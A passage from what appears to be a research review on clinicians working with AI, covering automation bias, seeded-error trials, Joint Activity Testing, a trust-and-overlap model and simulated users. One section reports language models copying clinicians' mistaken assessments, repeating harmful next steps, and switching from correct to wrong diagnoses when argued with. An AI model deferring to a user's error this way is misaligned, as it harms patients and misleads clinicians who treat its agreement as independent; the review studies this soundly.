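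Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. Other evidence suggests that experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions but doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

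Those drops are larger than the harm the wrong suggestions caused because they also include the lost benefit of a correct suggestion. Only a comparison with unaided readings can separate the two effects. The nursing study made that comparison, so it is better evidence that bad AI output can leave people worse off than having no AI.

### Joint Activity Testing

The nursing study used a method called Joint Activity Testing, which the Ohio State group has developed since 2020. By October 2021 it had tried the method in four fields, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*, a notice from the group's laboratory. The method measures how well people and a machine perform together as their task gets harder. As Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, explain, the aim is to anticipate how the team will handle situations that nobody has tested. In outline, it works like this:

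1. The researchers choose a measure of performance and a measure of challenge. In the nursing study, performance was how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients, and much of the challenge came from how misleading the AI was.
2. They select cases that cover the whole range, including some where the AI does well, some where it struggles and some where it fails.
3. People like the intended users work through the cases with and without each version of the tool.
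4. The researchers plot the team's performance against the level of challenge for each version. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page promoting the method to industry, calls this a Joint Performance Graph.
5. They look for brittleness, meaning a point at which performance collapses, and extend the pattern to estimate what would happen in harder cases.
6. The organisation uses the results to decide whether to adopt the tool, reject it or invest in improving it.

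The AI Frontiers article adds three rules for testing in safety-critical settings. The first is to test the AI together with people. The second is to use challenging cases across a range of AI performance, and to consider separately the cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails. The third is to avoid relying on patches for the failures a test reveals, because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. Designers should also help users notice and recover from unforeseen mistakes.

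The second rule is the most useful for medicine because it directly addresses the problem with averages. It is also easy to apply, at least in part, because any reader study that records the AI's output can report the gain over the clinician alone separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Most studies would have few cases where the AI was wrong, so the estimate for those cases would be imprecise unless the researchers had deliberately included more.

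Extrapolation is harder to justify because ten cases give few data points, and performance could fall suddenly just beyond the hardest one. Morey, Rayo and Woods call testing people and AI together the only reliable way at present to predict the effects of using them together, but their article gives no example of comparing such a prediction with what later happened in a hospital. They acknowledge that the method takes expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone, and they are developing software to speed it up.

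### Wrong advice from a language model

The nurses saw a number and some highlighted data. A language model can also give convincing reasons for a wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

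Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o along with their usual sources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings they listed for and against each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps.

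Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

The wrong recommendations probably lowered scores by about 28 points on the flawed cases, twice the 14-point overall difference. This estimate assumes that the two groups did equally well on the other cases, and that the scores average all six cases, as they appear to, of which only three contained errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been even larger among those who read the wrong advice.

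Qazi and colleagues attribute the result to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* defines this as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them, and traces the idea to aviation research. Automation bias overlaps with overreliance, but it is a proposed explanation for why clinicians follow wrong advice, while overreliance means only that they followed it.

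Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A physician may also be misled by a plausible but mistaken opinion from a colleague or in a referral letter. Both groups had GPT-4o, so the trial compared good and bad information from the same source and cannot rule out this explanation.

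Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving physicians identical advice, some correct and some wrong, and randomly labeling it as coming from an AI or from an experienced colleague. Suppose that with the AI label, accuracy falls from 85% when the advice is correct to 71% when it is wrong, a drop of 14 points. If accuracy also drops by 14 points with the colleague's label, Zwaan and colleagues are right. If it drops by only 7 points, the other 7 come from believing that a machine gave the advice, as automation bias predicts.

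A third group with no advice would show how much of the drop is harm from the wrong advice. If unaided physicians scored 76%, 9 of the 14 points would come from losing the benefit of correct advice and 5 from being misled by wrong advice. This group would also show how often physicians reach the same wrong diagnosis on their own, as doctors often did in the Madrid study of simulated consultations.

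The experiment would need many more than 44 physicians because measuring the difference between two drops takes about four times as many participants as measuring a single drop of the same size. It would also miss one possible cause, the fluent and confident style of language models, because the wording would be identical. Researchers could study that by varying the style as well as the label.

A wrong recommendation harms patients equally under either explanation, but prevention depends on which one is right. If physicians trust machines too much, warnings about AI could help. If any plausible mistake can mislead them, they need more accurate advice and ways to check it, whatever its source. Wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken the 20-hour course, although the trial had no untrained group that could show whether the course helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM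 Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, found that cues about the AI's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

### When the AI repeats the clinician's mistake

Errors can also pass from the clinician to the AI. A doctor who asks a language model for a second opinion may mention what they suspect, and the model may then repeat it as if it were an independent opinion.

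In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used 21 configurations of the models, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration listed possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's assessment, and the case with a misleading assessment that omitted the right diagnosis and recommended poor next steps. The researchers ran every condition 20 times per case. When they included an assessment, they instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

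With the expert's assessment, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average than with the case alone. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the right diagnosis was on the expert's list. With the misleading assessment, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often. The decline was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected.

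The models also repeated harmful advice. Clinicians rated how badly each poor next step could hurt the patient, and the table shows how many of these steps the models repeated, averaged over the 21 configurations:

| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
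| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

A doctor who asks once sees only one run, so the middle column overstates the risk in a single conversation. The models might also have recommended some of these steps unprompted. Subtracting the overlap found with the case alone leaves an increase ranging from about half a percentage point or less for Gemini 3 Pro to 34 points for GPT-4o.

These were simulations with short, tidy assessments, and Lopez and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' answers influenced a clinician. Newer models may also behave differently. But GPT-4o showed similar copying when the researchers gave it assessments that real clinicians had written in the earlier trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. The share of runs in which at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

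Copying undermines a common argument for having two decision-makers, which is that they will rarely both be wrong. If a clinician is wrong in 20% of cases and an AI in 15%, and their errors are independent, they are both wrong in only 3% (0.20 × 0.15). Errors are rarely fully independent even when the two never communicate, because some cases are hard for both. Showing the AI the clinician's opinion first makes their errors more closely linked, because the AI can copy the clinician's mistakes.

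Suppose that seeing the clinician's opinion makes this AI right in 95% of the cases where the clinician is right, but in only 50% of those where the clinician is wrong. The AI's overall accuracy rises slightly, from 85% to 86% (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50), but the share of cases where both are wrong rises from 3% to 10%. On yes-or-no questions, a diagnosis they agree on is now correct only 88% of the time, down from about 96% when their errors were independent. The clinician has more reason to doubt the AI's agreement, but can't see that anything has changed.

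An AI's score on case descriptions alone is a poor predictor of how often it will catch a clinician's mistakes once the clinician has told it their opinion. A test of the team should record the AI's answer before and after it sees the clinician's opinion. Clinicians can partly avoid this problem by asking for the AI's opinion before giving their own.

Choosing a model that changes its answer less readily isn't a complete solution either. In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues argued with the models about their final diagnosis. When GPT-4o was wrong, it always switched to the right diagnosis, but when it was right, it switched to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. More reasoning raised the share of right diagnoses that GPT-5 kept from 54% to 94%, but it lowered the share of wrong diagnoses that GPT-5 corrected when the clinician argued for the right one from 86% to 26%.

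## Predicting a team's performance before deployment

Nelson and Valentine want a team's performance to be predictable as well as measurable. Prediction would be useful in practice, but it is much harder than measurement.

Before patients depend on a system, its maker has to judge whether it is safe enough, which requires estimating how often harm will occur. Suppose a hospital reads 20,000 scans a year. If the team will miss 3 serious findings per 1,000 scans, it will miss 60 a year. If the maker knows only that the rate is between 1 and 10 per 1,000, the total could be anywhere from 20 to 200, and that range is too wide to show whether an extra check is worth adding.

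Hospitals have to choose between arrangements, such as two radiologists per mammogram or one radiologist with AI, before they see the results. The choice affects how many radiologists they hire and train. They also need an expected accuracy to compare with the team's results once the system is running. For example, getting 82% of cases right in the first month is a warning sign if the hospital expected 88%, but not if it expected 80%.

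The average gain across many hospitals is the easiest thing to predict, because differences between clinicians partly cancel out. That average may be all a regulator needs, but a hospital needs a forecast for its own clinicians and mix of cases, which is harder. The effect of a change, such as a new software version, is harder still to predict, because all the past results come from the old version.

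Clinicians also adapt to a system in ways that are hard to foresee, so any forecast should be treated as provisional. Measurement in use can't replace forecasting, because it comes too late for the first patients and deciding whether to keep the system still requires a prediction. A hospital that measured 85% last year and keeps the system is predicting a similar result next year. A hospital that makes no forecast usually assumes that its team will do as well as the readers in the maker's study.

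### A model of overlap and trust

A clinician and an AI often rely on the same evidence. If an AI flags a lung nodule because of an irregular edge that the radiologist has already noticed, the warning adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats it as independent confirmation counts the edge twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model of this for yes-or-no questions. They write about workers in general, but the model applies equally to clinicians. It has five quantities:

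- clinician capability, C: how much evidence the clinician has
- AI capability, A: how much evidence the AI has
- overlap, λ: the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has
- awareness, α: how fully the clinician allows for the overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully)
- trust, β: how much of the weight that the AI's evidence seems to deserve the clinician actually gives it, where 1 is full trust

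Evidence is a running total in this model. Clues that favour disease add to it and clues against disease subtract from it. For a clinician with capability C, the total averages C in the direction of the right answer, with a standard deviation of √(2C). The clinician is right whenever the total points the right way, which happens with this probability:

accuracy = Φ(C / √(2C)) = Φ(√(C / 2))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%, and a capability of 2 gives 84.1%.

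A clinician with AI multiplies each total by a weight and adds the two together:

team accuracy = Φ(r)

r = (w₁C + w₂A) / √(2 × (w₁²C + w₂²A + 2w₁w₂λA))

The top line is the average push towards the right answer, and the bottom line is the noise. The last term in the noise is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice. The weights on the clinician's evidence (w₁) and the AI's (w₂) depend on awareness and trust:

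w₁ = (C − αλA) / (C − α²λ²A)

w₂ = β × C(1 − αλ) / (C − α²λ²A)

For a clinician who ignores the overlap, α is 0 and the weights are simply 1 and β.

Suppose a clinician has capability 1, an AI has capability 2 and their overlap is 0.3. If the clinician ignores the overlap but trusts the AI fully, r is 3 / √8.4, or 1.035, and the team scores 85.0%, slightly better than the AI's 84.1%. If the clinician gives the AI only 0.285 of full trust, r falls to 0.905 and the team scores 81.7%.

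A clinician who allowed perfectly for the overlap and fully trusted the AI would score 85.3%. The less trusting clinician scores about 3.5 points lower. Ignoring the overlap accounts for 0.3 of those points, and low trust accounts for the other 3.2.

### When the team, the clinician or the AI does best

In this model, a clinician with full awareness and full trust never does worse with AI than alone, and never does worse than the AI. Any shortfall must come from how the clinician uses the evidence. For clinicians who ignore the overlap, Kong and colleagues worked out exactly when each arrangement is the most accurate. The team beats the clinician alone when

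A > C × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

and it beats the AI alone when

A < C × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

The team performs best when both conditions hold. The clinician should work alone below the lower limit, and the AI should work alone above the upper limit.

With a clinician capability of 1 (76% accuracy unaided), an overlap of 0.3 and full trust, the upper limit is an AI capability of 2.37, or 86.2% accuracy. With trust at 0.285, the limit drops to 1.47, or 80.4%. So an AI that scores 83% could help these clinicians or perform better without them, depending only on how much they trust it.

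The team scores lower than the clinician alone only if the AI is weak and the overlap is high. For example, if the AI's capability is 0.5, the overlap is 0.9 and the clinician trusts the AI fully, the team scores 75.3%, compared with 76.0% for the clinician alone. The table shows this case and the earlier ones, all for clinicians with capability 1 who ignore the overlap.

| AI capability | Overlap | Trust | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Best |
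| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 85.0% | Team |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.285 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 81.7% | AI alone |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 76.0% | 69.1% | 75.3% | Clinician alone |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.285 | 76.0% | 69.1% | 76.1% | Team, barely |

Clinicians who have little trust in an AI are protected when it is weak and redundant, but they lose much of the benefit when it is strong. Training clinicians to trust an AI fully is therefore not always the right aim. Kong and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to find what people miss, because less overlap between what the AI and people find raises the team's accuracy even if the AI's own accuracy stays the same.

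The harm in the third row is only 0.7 points, far less than misleading predictions caused in the experiment with nursing students. The two results don't conflict, because the formula averages over all cases and assumes that the AI conveys how strong its evidence is, so it can't show what happens when an AI is confidently wrong about one kind of patient. It also counts every error equally and treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely beforehand. Kong and colleagues extended it to moderately uneven odds, but that extension may not cover breast screening, where well under 1% of women have cancer.

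### A test with online workers

Kong and colleagues tested their ideas on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Participants answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. They were online workers recruited through Prolific, not clinicians, so their level of trust is not an estimate of how much doctors trust AI.

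Accuracy rose from 61.2% without AI to 82.4% with it, but participants gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved (confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). Teams with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Teams with Llama scored 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% Llama scored alone.

This pattern fits the model but doesn't test its forecasts, because Kong and colleagues didn't use the formula to predict these accuracies. A rough calculation with the formula, using their estimates, gives about 67% for people alone, which is too high, and 80% to 83% for teams with GPT-4o, which is too low. The formula would therefore have considerably underestimated the benefit of GPT-4o, probably partly because it assumes two possible answers and the questions had four.

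The overlap is also hard to estimate. One method put it at 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama, while another put it at 0.071 and 0.127, which reverses the order. The higher figures can't be right within the model, because the same method estimated that both AIs had at least about four times as much evidence as the participants. The participants could therefore already have had no more than about a quarter of either AI's evidence. Kong and colleagues prefer the lower figures. The choice affects forecasts, and in the example with capabilities of 1 and 2 and trust of 0.285, the predicted accuracy is 84.0% with an overlap of 0.071 and 80.2% with an overlap of 0.478.

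Perhaps more usefully for a hospital, Kong and colleagues also found that participants reacted to GPT-4o and Llama in much the same way when the analysis accounted for whether the person and the AI were each right. About 93% of the difference in benefit between the two AIs came from how often and when each was right (confidence interval 68% to 148%).

If clinicians behave like this too, a hospital could forecast how well they would perform with a replacement AI without first testing them with it. Suppose its clinicians adopt 60% of the current AI's corrections and keep 60% of their own right answers when the AI is wrong. The hospital runs the new AI on 1,000 past cases that clinicians read without AI and whose diagnoses are known. The AI and the clinician are both right in 710 cases, only the AI is right in 190, and only the clinician is right in 40. The forecast is 710 + 0.6 × 190 + 0.6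 × 40 = 848 correct decisions, or 84.8%.

Participants in ChatBench chatted with an unnamed "AI Chatbot" through the same interface, whichever model they had, but clinicians usually know which product they are using and what colleagues think of it. The way the product presents its answers matters too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study from August 2026, physicians adopted 64.3% of the AI's corrections and resisted 64.6% of its wrong answers when their own answer had been right. When they judged that a source the AI cited supported its answer, they adopted 77% of corrections but resisted only 35% of wrong answers. When they judged that no source did, they adopted 34% of corrections and resisted 92% of wrong answers. A forecast based on one version of a product could therefore be far off for another that cites its sources more persuasively.

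### Forecasting from separate scores

The simplest forecast uses only the clinician's score and the AI's score, measured separately. Chang and colleagues tried this for individual questions, with a statistical model that predicted the team's accuracy from the accuracy of people alone and of the AI alone. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.55 when people answered first and 0.63 when they went straight to the AI. The two scores therefore explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in team accuracy between questions. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because only a few people answered each question.

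The AI's score alone also predicted the team's average performance poorly. When the researchers made the models answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the models' scores differed from the team's by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely reduced the gap to 10 points. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them, so a buyer who compared only the models' own scores would have overestimated GPT-4o's advantage.

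Much of the loss happened before anyone had to decide whether to trust the AI. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. People often asked a different or vaguer question, and the AI answered that one. Doctors who consult a language model may lose accuracy in the same way. Lopez and colleagues' experiments show that what a clinician tells a model can also change its diagnosis. An AI that answers clinicians' questions therefore has no fixed accuracy to put into a formula, unlike software that reads a scan without input from the radiologist.

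Separate scores also don't show whether two parties make the same mistakes. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine in which a receiver combined messages from two senders. The researchers tested each sender separately and predicted the pair's accuracy by assuming that the senders' predictions were independent once the true answer was known. In a text task with 219 categories, this rule recommended 64 pairs, and all 64 did worse than a single sender given the whole budget. A hospital makes the same assumption if it multiplies a clinician's error rate by an AI's to estimate how often both will be wrong.

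Having the clinician and the AI judge the same cases is better because researchers can then count shared mistakes directly. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), whether complementarity is possible depends partly on how correlated the human's and the AI's errors are and how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Letting an algorithm combine or delegate

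An algorithm can combine the clinician's answer with the AI's probabilities, or decide which of the two should handle each case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proved that both methods have limits, although they may seem easier to predict than a clinician-AI team because a fixed rule replaces the clinician's reaction to the AI.

They assume that the clinician and the AI are each calibrated for the groups of patients they can tell apart. An AI that can distinguish only smokers from non-smokers is calibrated if its stated risk matches the actual rate in both groups. An expert can distinguish many more groups.

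The first proof concerns an algorithm that combines the AI's probabilities with a single answer from the clinician. The combined probabilities can remain calibrated for the AI's groups, but generally not for the clinician's. Suppose an AI estimates a 75% risk of cancer for each patient in a group. The clinician knows that half of them have a family history and a 90% risk, while the other half have a 60% risk. In the model, the clinician answers "cancer" for 90% of the first half and 60% of the second. Of the patients with that answer, 78% have cancer, so the algorithm assigns each of them a 78% risk. This is too low for those with a family history and too high for the others, because the clinician's answer doesn't include how sure they were.

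The overlap problem also affects methods that combine the clinician's answer with the AI's output. A common one assumes that the two are independent among patients with the same true diagnosis. Suppose the AI puts the risk of cancer at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The clinician also says "cancer", which this clinician does for 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. The method therefore multiplies the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, or 94%. That may be right if the clinician learned something new by talking to the patient, but if the clinician only looked at the same scan and the AI had already extracted everything useful from it, the risk is still 80%.

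Nalisnick and colleagues tested this prediction with 28,997 judgements of everyday photographs by 145 people. The people and the AI received the same images, and the best-calibrated version of the AI never produced the best human-AI combination. The researchers then used pictures of skin lesions, with other AI models simulating the human. The best-calibrated AI produced the best combination only when the simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, while the AI had the picture.

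Delegation has a different weakness, which is that the algorithm assigning the cases must be able to identify those in which the clinician is more likely to be right. It has to make finer distinctions as the clinician's expertise increases. At the extreme, it would have to contain nearly all of the clinician's knowledge, and the hospital might then not need the clinician's answer.

An algorithm that assigns cases to either the clinician or the AI can't assign every case correctly if the clinician uses information the algorithm can't see. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases of a certain type. Clinicians are right in 95% of them when the patient can describe the symptoms clearly and in 55% when the patient can't, and each situation is equally common. Clinicians average 75%, so the algorithm sends every case to the AI, and the system is right 80% of the time. If the algorithm could identify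 the patients who describe their symptoms clearly, it would send them to clinicians, and the system would be right 87.5% of the time. More data won't close this 7.5-point gap unless it includes information that distinguishes the two groups of patients.

For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues consider combination the more natural choice when clinicians have a lot of information that the AI lacks. Their proofs don't account for learning over time, and most of their support comes from simulations. But their work shows why forecasting is still difficult with a fixed rule: the developer has to know what the clinicians know, and some of that is never recorded.

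### Simulated users

Simulating clinicians in software could let a maker test hundreds of designs overnight. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a testbed of this kind for mental health diagnosis. It simulates policies for confirming, overriding or deferring the AI's suggestions and measures the effect on diagnoses. The testbed is useful for exploring consequences, such as what would happen if clinicians overrode a fifth of the suggestions, but it can't predict how many a hospital's own clinicians will override.

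Language models might predict that behaviour, and some evidence from outside medicine is encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users with 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. The best simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, and their ratings of AI assistants correlated with people's ratings at 0.7.

Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on the conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159. Before training, the simulator rarely made the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well people would do. The table shows how closely each method's predictions followed the real accuracy of people using the AI on each question.

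| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator was a worse predictor than the AI's own score. Training helped a lot, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than the AI's own score. Its predictions still missed by 15 to 17 points on average, and training it required thousands of real conversations.

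Reliance is even harder to simulate. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. People relied on confidently worded answers about college mathematics 90% of the time and on hesitantly worded ones 15% of the time. Phi 3.5, one of the language models used to simulate people, relied on the confident answers 95% of the time and the hesitant ones 83% of the time, so it largely missed the effect of the wording. Another, Qwen 0.5B, never relied on the AI.

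In a separate test with larger models, the best simulator's reliance rates were off by 22.5 points on average. It also predicted the differences between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumed no differences (an error of 8.3 points versus 4.6). Wang and Hu tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Stronger models may do better, but their predictions would need to be checked against data from real people.

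Simulated users can make an AI system look better or worse than it is, so a maker can't correct the errors by subtracting a fixed amount. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely vague or frustrated, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated shoppers overestimated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. The tests were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

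The clearest medical example is a study of the general public rather than clinicians. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, less often than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

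Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated ones. The simulated users scored higher than the real ones, and their results for each scenario were only weakly related to those of real people. In 16 of 30 sampled real conversations, the user's first message left out important information. A simulated patient probably passes on more of the scenario because its instructions contain the full text. Clinicians would presumably give better descriptions than the public, so the gap between simulated and real users may be smaller for them, but these results are no reason to assume it disappears.

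Kulveit and colleagues expect simulated users to underrepresent tiredness, emotions and cognitive biases, all of which matter in a busy hospital. Simulations are still useful for finding obvious faults in a design and choosing which versions to test with clinicians, but they are not accurate enough to estimate the rates of harm that a risk analysis needs.

### Moving to another hospital

Even if a hospital knew the average gain exactly, it would not know how its own staff would perform with the AI. Suppose the average gain among radiologists is exactly 3 points, and individual gains vary around it with a standard deviation of 4. About 23% of radiologists would do worse with the AI. The average gain at a hospital with five radiologists would usually fall between −0.5 and 6.5 points.

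Hospitals may not be able to predict from experience which clinicians will benefit from AI assistance. In the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, non-experts gained more than experts. But in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists across 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected them.

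Smaller studies differ on which radiologists improve most with AI. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced improved most, but the overall rise in accuracy, from 75.4% to 78.3%, could be due to chance. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 different ones with it. The average score rose by 20 points for juniors, 25 for the middle group and 17 for seniors. The juniors' rise was the only one that was not statistically significant, although it was larger than the seniors'. Some of the improvement may have come from the second set of X-rays being easier.

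*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people's ability at a task alone is only moderately correlated with their ability at it with AI, so their rankings change when they start to work with AI, though the best performers are likely to stay at the top. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), an experiment on scoring sleep recordings, found that the benefit of AI assistance varied considerably between scorers, although assistance made their results more alike.

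A hospital could instead test its own clinicians, but a short test measures each clinician's gain imprecisely. If a radiologist reads 60 cases with and without AI, and the AI changes whether the answer is right in about a fifth of them, the measured gain has a standard error of nearly 6 points. If the radiologist gains 12 points and the average gain is 3, most of the difference is probably luck. With the same spread of true gains as before, the best forecast gives the radiologist's own result about a third of the weight and the average the rest, which predicts a gain of about 6 points.

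The mix of cases also changes the result. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 8 points on subtle cases and lowers it by 1 point on easy ones. A reader study with equal numbers of each would find a gain of 3.5 points, but a hospital where only 20% of cases are subtle should expect a gain of 0.8 points. A hospital can easily make this correction if the study reports its results by type of case. The correction works only if the AI has the same effect on each type in both places, which may not be true if the hospital has different scanners or its radiologists know more about their patients than the study's readers did.

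Kong and colleagues warn that the trust and awareness they measured may not carry over to medicine. They suggest estimating both from experiments like the one in Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in which professional radiologists diagnosed X-rays with and without AI and an expert panel supplied the reference standard. AI predictions did not necessarily improve the radiologists' performance. The data would show whether this was due to low trust, ignored overlap or something else, at least for that AI and that task.

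Any such estimate also applies only to a particular period, because clinicians' trust in a system can change. They may start out sceptical and come to rely on it after months of good results, or lose faith after one memorable mistake. The model of Kong and colleagues has a fixed level of trust, so it can describe the first week or the second year but not how trust changes between them. Forecasters should therefore state which period their estimate covers.

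### Checking a forecast against what happens

None of these researchers predicted how clinicians would perform with an AI and then compared the prediction with results on real patients. Chang and colleagues tested their simulator on questions it had not seen, and *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* reports some predictions that were recorded before the test. Both are good practices, but neither experiment took place in a clinic. The article on Joint Activity Testing doesn't report a comparison of predictions with results on real patients either. Nelson and Valentine's demand for predictable performance is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a maker can meet it.

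The missing study would not be especially difficult to run. A hospital could start with a silent trial, running the AI on live data without showing its output to clinicians, to measure how often it is right on each type of case. Some of the hospital's clinicians would then judge past cases before and after seeing the AI's output, which would show how often they adopt its corrections and resist its mistakes. The hospital would use these figures to predict the team's accuracy, and would publish the prediction, with a range, before switching the system on.

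If the team were about 85% accurate on 1,000 later cases with confirmed diagnoses, the measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a forecast of 85% from one of 80%, but not from one of 84%. The hospital should also compare its forecast with a simpler one that assumes its team will do as well as the readers in the maker's study. If the simpler forecast comes just as close to the measured result, the extra work isn't worth repeating elsewhere.

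## Interface and workflow choices that change team performance

AI makers and hospitals choose whether clinicians answer before or after seeing the AI's output, what the output contains, how often it appears and what clinicians learn about it beforehand.

### Who answers first

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion of pneumonia first may look for signs of pneumonia and never seriously consider a blood clot in the lung. Asking the doctor to answer before seeing the suggestion should reduce this risk, but the doctor may then anchor on their own answer and dismiss a good correction.

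Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial with 70 US physicians, 39 of them in specialist training. The AI was GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a physician. Participants had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the AI and could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis, and could revise their answers.

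The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently and then combine its view with the physician's in a table. The table listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both) and the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group saw the table straight away, while the AI-first group could call it up after reading the AI's own analysis. Physicians could then question the AI or argue with it.

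Graders who didn't know where each answer came from marked it on a 19-point scale covering the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the next steps.

| Arrangement | Average score | Answers marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional resources only | 75% | 146 |
| AI second | 82% | 146 |
| AI first | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 90% in the abstract, 87% in the detailed results | 30 |

Physicians scored 9.9 points higher with the AI first than with conventional resources (confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points higher with the AI second (4.0 to 9.6). The AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over the teams was not statistically significant.

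The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, because the trial had no separate control group. Part of that group's gain could therefore come from reconsidering the case. The AI also made some answers worse. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect care, the AI-second group's scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

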